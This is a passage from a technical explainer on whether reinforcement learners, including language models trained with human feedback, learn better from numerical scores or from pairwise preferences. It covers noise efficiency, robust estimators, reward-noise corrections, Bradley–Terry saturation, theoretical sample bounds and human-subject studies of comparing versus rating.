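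- **Laplace noise** (exponential tails on both sides) with scale $b$: $g(0) = 1/(4b)$ and $s^2 = 4b^2$, so the efficiency is exactly 1.
- **Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom** (a bell curve with heavy tails): $g(0) = 5\sqrt3/(12\pi)$ and $s^2 = 6$, so the efficiency is $12.5/\pi^2$, or about 1.27.
- **Cauchy noise**: $g(0) = 1/(2\pi)$ at unit scale, but the variance is infinite, so the efficiency is unbounded. The average of a thousand Cauchy scores is no more precise than a single score, while the win rate still settles down.

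With Gaussian noise, comparing scores instead of averaging them wastes about a third of the data. Much of that waste is avoidable, because more preferences can be derived from the same scores. Comparing every score of A with every score of B, as the Mann–Whitney test does, multiplies the efficiency by 1.5. The table gives the efficiency, relative to averaging, of both kinds of comparison, the difference of the two medians, and the best method for someone who knows the noise distribution.

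| Noise in each score | Each score compared once | All scores of A against all of B | Difference of medians | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.27 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 2 |
| Cauchy | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

No method beats the last column, as the data-processing inequality requires. With Laplace or Cauchy noise, medians need only half as many scores as single comparisons do. But making every possible comparison comes close to the best possible result for both Gaussian and Student-t noise, which is useful when the kind of noise is unknown. These figures hold for symmetric noise and small gaps.

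### Other remedies for noisy scores

Clipping scores is the simplest way to limit the effect of outliers while keeping more of the magnitudes than a comparison does. In the outlier example, a fault adds 500 to 2 per cent of B's returns of 8. Capping every return at 20 lowers B's average from 18 to 8.24, which is below A's 10 again. However, the designer has to know roughly how high returns can go without a fault.

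Median-of-means requires no such limit. It splits the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages, as *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) describes. If 99 of B's episodes are split into 11 groups of nine, the result is exactly 8 unless six or more groups contain a fault, which happens about once in 200 attempts.

Unlike a win rate, this estimate approaches the true mean as the groups grow. If the extra 500 is a real prize, groups of 5,000 episodes have averages close to 18, so the median of those averages is too. But if the 500 is a fault, large groups also include it in the estimate. The group size determines how rare an extreme value must be before the learner ignores it.

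Median-of-means requires repeated trials of the same action, which a learner facing new situations may not get. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* therefore uses Huber regression, whose penalty grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones.

Numerical methods can handle heavy-tailed noise without reducing the scores to comparisons. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) mentions asset returns and network delays among the sources of such noise. Most of the theory concerns bandit problems, in which a choice has no effect on later choices. Performance is measured by regret, the reward lost over $T$ choices compared with always making the best one. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026), robust averages typically give a worst-case regret that grows as $T^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between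 1 and 2 and the noise has a finite moment of order $\alpha$. If the variance is finite, $\alpha$ is 2 and the regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the usual rate for light-tailed noise. *Quantile of Means* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to full reinforcement learning, for non-negative losses with finite variance.

Robust averages work when most scores are roughly right. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, deal with rewards that are often wrong and biased in one direction. They assume that the errors follow a confusion matrix $C$, which gives the probability of each recorded reward level for each true level. Their method replaces every recorded reward with a surrogate that equals the true reward on average.

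Take rewards of 1 and 0. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the sensor records a true 1 as 0, and $e_0$ the chance that it records a true 0 as 1. The surrogates are

$$\hat r(1) = \frac{1-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad \hat r(0) = \frac{-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

With $e_1 = 0.2$ and $e_0 = 0.1$, the learner replaces a recorded 1 with a surrogate reward of 1.29 and a recorded 0 with −0.14. The surrogate averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14$, which is 1 apart from rounding, when the true reward is 1, and 0 when the true reward is 0.

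This correction adds variance. Wang, Liu and Li prove that their version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needs at most about $1/\det(C)^2$ times as many samples as it would with true rewards. For two reward levels, $\det(C) = 1 - e_0 - e_1$. By this bound, the example above needs up to about twice as many samples, and error rates of 40 per cent in both directions require up to about 25 times as many. If the two rates add up to 1, the recorded reward is unrelated to the true one and no correction is possible. The learner can estimate $C$ by treating the most frequent recorded reward for each state and action as the true one, but this only works if the same state and action always give the same true reward.

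A test of the method used a cart-and-pole task that gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, with some of the rewards changed to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, a deep Q-learning agent averaged 17 points when trained on the recorded rewards and 189 when trained on surrogates computed from an estimated matrix. Preferences derived from the recorded rewards would not have helped, because the average reward is −0.4 per step when 70 per cent of the rewards flip. The shorter of two attempts would therefore usually be preferred.

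The gains were less consistent on Atari games. At a noise level of 0.3, the estimated correction raised the average score over five games by 81 per cent but lowered the score in one, Seaquest, from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the noise model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

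*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. Wrong verdicts shrink the difference in expected reward between any two policies to $1 - e_0 - e_1$ times its true size. The better policy still has the higher expected reward, but the paper proves that uncorrected training settles at a lower accuracy. This happens because the reward differences shrink while the penalty for departing from the original model stays the same size. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics tasks.

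### Saturation

A comparison conveys less about the size of a gap as the gap grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, let $p$ be the probability that A beats B. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is $1-p$ when A wins and $-p$ when it loses. The variance of this slope is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can pin down the gap:

$$(1-p)^2\,p + p^2(1-p) = p(1-p)$$

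After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| True gap | Probability that the better one wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 88,000 |

At a gap of 5, the worse behaviour wins about once in 150 comparisons, and almost all the evidence about the size of the gap comes from those upsets. A numerical score with constant noise measures a gap of 5 as precisely as a gap of 0. Derived preferences also become less informative as the gap grows. With Gaussian noise, their efficiency falls from 0.64 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 when the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, and to 0.015 when the gap is three times that standard deviation.

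This doesn't matter to a learner that only has to choose between the two behaviours, since a win rate of 99.3 per cent clearly shows which is better. It matters when the learner judges policies by comparing each with the same weak opponent. Suppose one policy is 5 units better than the opponent and another is 6 units better. Their win rates are 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, and separating these by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons for each policy. If the learner compares the two policies with each other instead, it needs about 15 comparisons to tell them apart by the same margin of two standard errors.

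### When comparing beats scoring

Shah and colleagues (2014) ask how much more accurate a judge's comparisons must be than the judge's scores to make up for containing only one bit each. They consider $d$ items with unknown qualities between $-B$ and $B$, and a budget of $n$ judgements. A score is the item's quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Under the Thurstone model, a comparison is the sign of two items' difference in quality after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. Scores are spread evenly over the items, and comparisons evenly over the pairs.

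Theorem 1 concerns the minimax risk, the squared error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. For large enough $n$, the risk per item with scores is exactly

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and the risk per item with comparisons lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

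where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

Both risks are proportional to $d/n$, so collecting more judgements or adding more items doesn't change which method is better. That depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, and comparing is better if $\sigma_o$ is low enough.

The constants are too loose to show how low that is. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparing has lower risk than scoring only if $\sigma_c$ is at least nine times $\sigma_o$. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, the required ratio rises to about 100. The real threshold can be much easier to meet. For many items of nearly equal quality, a large-sample calculation gives comparisons a risk per item of about $(\pi/4)\,d\sigma_o^2/n$. Comparing then has lower risk whenever $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. Shah and colleagues recommend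 measuring both noise levels on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

Saturation appears in the theorem through $\kappa$, which approaches zero as $B$ grows. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error has no upper limit if $B$ can be arbitrarily large. The total squared error also depends on which pairs the judge compares. It grows as $d^2/n$ if the judge compares all pairs, or every item with one central item. If the judge compares each item only with its neighbours in a chain, it grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$.

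### Searching with comparisons

A learner usually wants to find a good policy, and that doesn't require an accurate value for every behaviour it tries. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, study this kind of search. The task is to find the minimum of a function $f$ of $n$ parameters using $T$ queries. One kind of query returns $f(x)$ plus zero-mean noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The other compares two points and is correct with probability at least

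$$\tfrac12 + \min\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x)-f(y)|^{a}\}$$

The exponent $a$, which the paper writes as $\kappa - 1$, describes how quickly the comparison becomes unreliable as the two values approach each other. Comparing two evaluations with Gaussian noise gives $a = 1$.

With noisy evaluations, no method can guarantee an expected error below a constant times $\sqrt{n\sigma^2/T}$. With comparisons and $a = 1$, the lower bound is a constant times $\sqrt{n/T}$. The paper gives an algorithm that uses only comparisons and adjusts one parameter at a time. Its expected error is at most about $n\sqrt{n/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many queries with either kind of feedback. The algorithm's extra factor of $n$ could mean many more queries for a policy with many parameters.

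This fits the efficiency calculation. Near the minimum, the points still worth comparing have almost the same value, so the sign of a Gaussian difference keeps a fixed 64 per cent of the information. Saturation affects only the early part of the search, when large gaps in value make the right search direction obvious.

If the judge is right with the same probability no matter how close the two points are, then $a = 0$ and the error shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt{T/n}$, much faster than is guaranteed with noisy evaluations. But that would require a judge who can detect arbitrarily small differences.

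The result assumes that $f$ is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum) and that its slope changes smoothly. It also assumes that the algorithm can query any point, with fresh noise each time. The expected return of a neural-network policy is generally not bowl-shaped, so the result doesn't guarantee equal rates in deep reinforcement learning.

### From preferences back to rewards

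Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), avoid that assumption by converting preferences back into rewards and passing them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They assume that a true reward exists and that a known function, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The conversion works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory $\tau_0$ as a reference.
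2. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory $\tau$, check all the reward functions that still fit the data. If they nearly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$, return that value without asking the judge.
3. If they disagree, ask the judge to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. Convert the win rate into a number, return it as the reward, and discard the reward functions that fit it badly.

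If $\tau$ wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward of about 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.2. The true reward of $\tau_0$ is still unknown, but this only shifts every trajectory's reward by the same amount.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the learner needs no more episodes than the underlying algorithm would need with slightly inaccurate rewards. In a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, and with comparisons of single steps, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes about

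$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes and}\ \frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the choice-probability curve over the range of possible reward differences.

The judge therefore has to make the extra comparisons, and there can be very many of them. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is $p(1-p)$, which is also the measure of information in a comparison. $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if the largest gap is 1, and about 23,000 if it is 5. Part of that increase comes from the proof, which treats every win rate as if it varied as much as a fair coin. The win rate varies much less when one side nearly always wins, and the information calculation suggests that the number of comparisons grows more like $1/\alpha$, which is about 150 for a gap of 5. The procedure also assumes that repeated judgements of the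 same pair are independent, which is doubtful if one person makes them all.

The learner must also know the choice-probability curve. In a version of an example from the paper's proofs, outcome U beats V 70 per cent of the time, V beats W 80 per cent of the time, and U beats W 90.3 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these frequencies with values of 0.847 for U, 0 for V and −1.386 for W. A curve made of straight segments fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If one action always leads to V, it is worth 0 under both curves. If another leads to U with probability 0.61 and to W otherwise, it is worth −0.02 under Bradley–Terry and +0.005 under the other curve, so which action is better depends on the curve. No number of comparisons among these three outcomes can show which curve is right.

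No reward function can explain some preferences, such as those that form a cycle. For these, the paper's method looks for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. It finds one by treating the problem as a game between two copies of the learner.

### Dependence on the reward range

Until recently, every known guarantee for collecting preferences during language-model training under the Bradley–Terry model grew exponentially with the reward range, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues trace the exponential growth to the flat part of the Bradley–Terry curve. Converting an error in a win rate into an error in a reward requires dividing by the curve's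 slope, which is close to $e^{-R}$ when the reward gap $R$ is large. Some training methods make this worse by comparing each new response with one from the original model, so the gap widens as the trained model improves.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent as training proceeds. It trains a policy against a fixed opponent for a while, makes the result the new opponent, and repeats this about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. Each round improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, until the gaps that matter lie on the steep part of the curve. The number of samples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy is then about

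$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the preference model and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features.

This answers the theoretical question, but $R^7$ still grows quickly. Ignoring constants, it is larger than $e^R$ for every range $R$ from 2 to 21. The advice to use stronger opponents has some experimental support. Chen and colleagues trained one language model on pairs of its own current responses, and another on pairs that each included a response from the original model. After two rounds, both beat the original model about 87 per cent of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second, so the win rate against a weak opponent largely failed to reflect the difference in reward.

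Other recent work reduces the number of samples needed in different ways. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound that matches the best bounds for similar reward-based algorithms, apart from an extra factor of $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how flat the choice-probability curve becomes. If $\kappa$ is $1/\alpha$, as is usual in such bounds, the number of samples grows as $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha^2$. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) obtains regret that is polynomial in all the model's parameters by directing comparisons at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its proof covers only bandit problems.

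Very small gaps cause the opposite difficulty, because when the candidates are about equally good, the labels are close to coin tosses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, finding the better of two behaviours with a confidence of two standard errors takes about 15 comparisons if the reward gap is 1, and about 1,600 if it is 0.1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves a limit on what any method can achieve with a fixed number of preferences, and the limit depends on the label noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

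## Are people more reliable when they compare than when they score?

On quick tasks, people usually make fewer mistakes when they compare two things than when they score each one. The advantage varies a lot, and people who train simulated robots seem to do about as well with simple ratings. Mistakes are also hard to count, because a judge who disagrees with the reward function may be using a different standard.

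### Comparing without scoring

People can compare two things without scoring either, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit elicited preferences. For example, someone who hears two piano notes can often tell which is higher without knowing the frequency of either. Scoring the notes would require converting pitch into hertz, which most people do badly.

Suppose the true qualities of two items differ by 1, and a judge's scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the scores put the items in the wrong order 24 per cent of the time. If the same judge compares the items directly, and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge picks the wrong one about 2 per cent of the time. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges have such an advantage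 when they compare.

### Seven experiments with crowd workers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 subjects, who received 20 cents each. The researchers randomly gave each subject one of two versions of the same questions. In one, the subject answered every question with a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, the subject saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer.

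To make the two versions comparable, the researchers converted each subject's numerical answers into orderings by comparing the answers to consecutive questions. They counted a tie as half an error, the average from breaking it with a coin toss. Five of the tasks had known correct answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image search results, did not, so their "error" is the rate at which subjects disagreed with each other.

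| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
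| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, but the gap ranged from 29 percentage points for distances to 2 for taglines. People who estimated distances had an error rate of 46 per cent, which is close to guessing, so their estimates contained almost no information about which cities were further apart. People who compared distances were wrong 17 per cent of the time. One plausible reason for the difference is that people could picture a map but had little idea of the mileage. Rating a tagline for originality or clarity requires no unfamiliar unit, which may be why comparing helped little with taglines.

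The numbers in each converted pair came from the same person, so these results are not caused by some people giving higher numbers than others. Someone who overestimates every age by ten years still orders the photographs correctly. The extra errors must come from ties and from inconsistency between a person's answers. Pairs of scores from different people would probably produce more errors.

Comparing also took about a quarter to three-quarters as long as scoring. But these times are for a whole task, and one comparison covers two questions, so they don't show how much faster a single judgement is.

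A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better final estimate, because a score also contains information about size. Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating the true answers from their responses. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a difference far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. The researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the squared error. This gave the comparisons a scale they lacked, but it also corrected any scores that were uniformly too high or too low.

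### Raters who use different scales

When several people give scores, one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 4. A common remedy is to keep only each person's ranking of the items. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this can discard useful information, even if all we know about the scales is that each person gives higher scores to better items.

In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method chooses the item with the higher score with probability

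$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any function that increases with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. The larger the gap, the more the method trusts it.

Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3. A strict reviewer reports the true value and a lenient one adds 1.

| Reviewer of the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Chance of choosing correctly |
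|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Lenient | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 57 per cent of the time. It works because the gap between the scores is larger when the lenient reviewer scores the better item. The same reasoning holds for any two increasing scales. If the worse item gets the higher score under one assignment, the better item gets the higher score by a larger margin under the other.

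Wang and Shah prove that the randomness is necessary, since no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case. Always choosing the higher score is right only half the time in this example, because the lenient reviewer always gives the higher score. For any deterministic rule that sometimes chooses the lower score, there is a case where both reviewers use the same scale and the rule does no better than guessing.

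If the reviewers are well calibrated, always choosing the higher score would be right every time, while their random method was right only about 62 per cent of the time in simulation. With one biased reviewer, the random method was right about 55 per cent of the time.

The rankings in this result are derived from scores, so the data-processing inequality already guaranteed that scores could do at least as well. Surprisingly, scores do strictly better when the distortion is arbitrary. This doesn't show that people score more reliably than they compare, because the main analysis assumes that each reviewer's scores always agree with that reviewer's ranking. Under that assumption, a single reviewer who had seen both items would always have ranked them correctly. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind, where people take their time, and they note that the assumption may fail in quick crowd tasks,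 where ranking is also often easier and faster.

### Ratings and comparisons for training agents

The evidence favoring comparisons is weaker when people judge a moving robot than when they judge a circle. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a direct test with 20 participants. Each spent 30 minutes rating single clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better clip in each pair. The two sessions came in random order, and the clips lasted one or two seconds. In the two tasks with a known reward function, agents trained on the ratings did about as well as agents trained on the comparisons, or better.

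Participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Since each comparison involves two clips, they got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. But a good-or-bad rating and a comparison each yield one bit, so rating collected more bits per minute. In one task, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because the two clips often looked alike. Participants also found comparing more demanding, though they liked the two methods equally.

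With six or seven people per task, this study can't establish that ratings are better in general. It also measured the trained agents, not how often people made mistakes. Still, it counts against the idea that comparing is always easier. A clip of a robot falling over is easy to rate as bad, but choosing between two such clips takes some thought and teaches the agent little.

More detailed ratings are less consistent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to give 100 ratings each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using as many rating levels as they liked. The participants used between 4 and 12 levels and often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns. Some used a level only once.

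The paper's learning method, R4, handles this by using only the order of the levels. It takes one behaviour from each level, ranks them by the return that the reward model predicts, and penalises the squared difference between that rank and the human rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. An earlier method instead fits the predicted returns for each level into a fixed band. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns, and they did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that inconsistent ratings can be good enough to learn from, but not that they are as reliable as comparisons, because no participant made comparisons.

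Ratings become harder to use when people's standards change during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied recordings of 50 people who continuously rated agents between −1 and 1 as the agents learned three visual games. Nearly identical behaviour received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal.

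To address this, they derive preferences only from scores given close together. They take ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compare every pair, which gives 45 preferences. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, they record a tie. Suppose someone gives good behaviour 0.6 and poor behaviour 0.2 early on, but a few minutes later, with higher standards, gives the same behaviours 0.1 and −0.3. Comparing scores across the session would rank the early poor behaviour (0.2) above the later good behaviour (0.1), whereas comparing scores within either short window ranks the two behaviours correctly.

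When the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained on these preferences beat agents trained to predict the raw scores in all three games. When it came from all 50 people, the preference-trained agents did slightly worse than the raw-score agents in one game, Find Treasure. Ji and Chen also combined the reward models fitted to different people by having them vote on each pair, which gave the best results with both groups. But none of the raw-score agents pooled scores across people, so some of the gain from voting may come from pooling instead of comparing.

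These preferences were derived from scores, so the improvement over raw scores comes from removing the drift, not from people being better at comparing. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen instead compared scores from across the whole session. Subtracting each person's recent average might also have removed much of the drift.

Comparisons and ratings can also be combined. Wirth and colleagues mention a 2015 method by Kupcsik and colleagues that accepts both. Its experiments suggested that a mixture worked better, though Wirth and colleagues say the question needs more experiments with people. Such experiments are still fairly rare. A review cited by Kharyal and colleagues found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 with people other than themselves.

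### What people look for in a clip

Learning from preferences also requires an assumption about what people are comparing, usually that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge clips more by how good the agent's decisions were. The paper measures this by the clip's regret, which is how much the agent's actions reduced the return it could still have achieved.

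Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, but the usual model predicts that they are equally likely to choose either.

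The two criteria can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car that was about to crash gets away with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash penalty comes after the clip ends, but the second has the lower regret.

To find out which criterion people use, Knox and colleagues taught subjects the rules of a delivery game, including the dollar value of every outcome, and then asked each subject to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Regret predicted these better than summed reward did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that regret typically gave the choice people made a probability of 57 per cent, compared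 with 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing, so regret still leaves much of what people chose unexplained.

The regret model, which described the preferences better, also produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model when there were few preferences to learn from. Both models produced near-optimal policies when there were many. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

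### When the learner assumes the wrong criterion

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner fits each action's optimal advantage instead of its reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The optimal advantage is the action's regret with a minus sign. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2.

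Treating the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. It may learn faster, because each reward immediately shows whether the action was a mistake. This may explain why the usual method works well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

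Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether every step's fitted value is too high by the same amount, because the excess cancels. In the example, walking a four-step circuit back to the same place wastes four steps and has a total advantage of −4. If each fitted value is 1.1 too high, the circuit earns 0.4 per lap, and the agent can collect more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state avoids this problem, because a constant excess doesn't change which action has the highest value.

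The same cancellation causes trouble even if people do judge by summed reward. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes it from −1 to +1 without changing any comparison between clips of equal length, but the agent now does best by never finishing. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model did extremely badly in such tasks unless they corrected for this.

One can also try to change how people judge instead of changing the learner's assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some subjects each clip's summed reward and others its regret. Each group's choices came to fit the displayed number better, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked within the same game. In a new game, subjects who had learned summed reward still applied it, but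 training in regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect that this training was too tiring. Rewording the question had smaller effects, which were significant only in some settings.

### Random mistakes and different criteria

A random mistake and a different criterion look the same in a single recorded preference. Both count as errors if the researcher checks them against the reward function. Suppose a judge cares about regret and presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. If summed reward and regret favour the same clip in 80 per cent of pairs and opposite clips in the rest, the judge disagrees with summed reward in

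$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 26\%$$

of pairs. A majority vote among many such judges, with independent slips, would remove nearly all the random mistakes. But disagreement would fall only to 20 per cent, because all the judges favour regret where the two criteria conflict.

Published error rates for human comparisons can include both slips and judgments based on something other than the reward function. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts had an error rate of 12.8 per cent when they compared clips in pairs and 10.8 per cent when they used an interface for comparing groups of clips. The group interface may have prevented slips, or it may have led experts to judge by something closer to the reward function.

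Other disagreements are deliberate. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other robot's movements looked clumsy. They would probably give the same answer if asked again. These labels are systematically wrong if the designer wants only speed, but if the designer wants graceful movement, they correct the reward function, much as people's preference for an upright robot helped Christiano and colleagues' Ant.

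Asking the same person about the same pair twice, some time apart, helps to separate random mistakes from a stable criterion. Random mistakes often change on the second attempt, while someone applying a stable criterion gives the same answer. Agreement between different people is less informative about accuracy, since they may share a criterion that the designer didn't intend. Scores have the same ambiguity. When Kharyal and colleagues' participants gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns, they may have been inconsistent or noticed something that the return didn't measure.

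## What happens when scores and preferences compete in control tasks?

Learning from preferences has outperformed learning from scores in several control experiments, but nearly all of them used rewards without added noise. The gains came from other advantages, such as wasting less data or avoiding badly scaled rewards. In two studies that added noise to both preferences and scores, neither was clearly more robust.

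### Learning from every clear difference between actions

Cheng and colleagues built their pendulum controller with preference-based approximate policy iteration, which improves a policy in rounds:

1. Choose a sample of states.
2. From each state, try every action in several simulated runs, following the current policy after the first step, and average the returns.
3. Test each pair of actions for a significant difference in return. If there is one, record a preference for the better action in that state.
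4. Train a new policy on the recorded preferences and return to step 1.

An older method, approximate policy iteration, simulates the actions in the same way but records a training example only if one action is significantly better than all the others. It then trains a classifier to pick that action.

Requiring one action to be proven best wastes a lot of information. Suppose the pole leans right, and the simulated runs average 40 steps after a hard push right, 39 after a gentler push right, 20 after no push and 5 after a push left. The test can't distinguish 40 from 39, so the older method learns nothing from this state. The preference-based method records five of the six possible preferences, including that both pushes to the right are better than no push.

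Actions proven to be the best become rarer as the number of available actions grows. Cheng and colleagues tested 3, 5, 9 and 17 strengths of push, evenly spaced from full force left to full force right. With 17, neighbouring pushes differ by 6.25 newtons, while every push had a random error of up to 10 newtons in either direction. They also tested mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both tasks had noisy actions and exact rewards.

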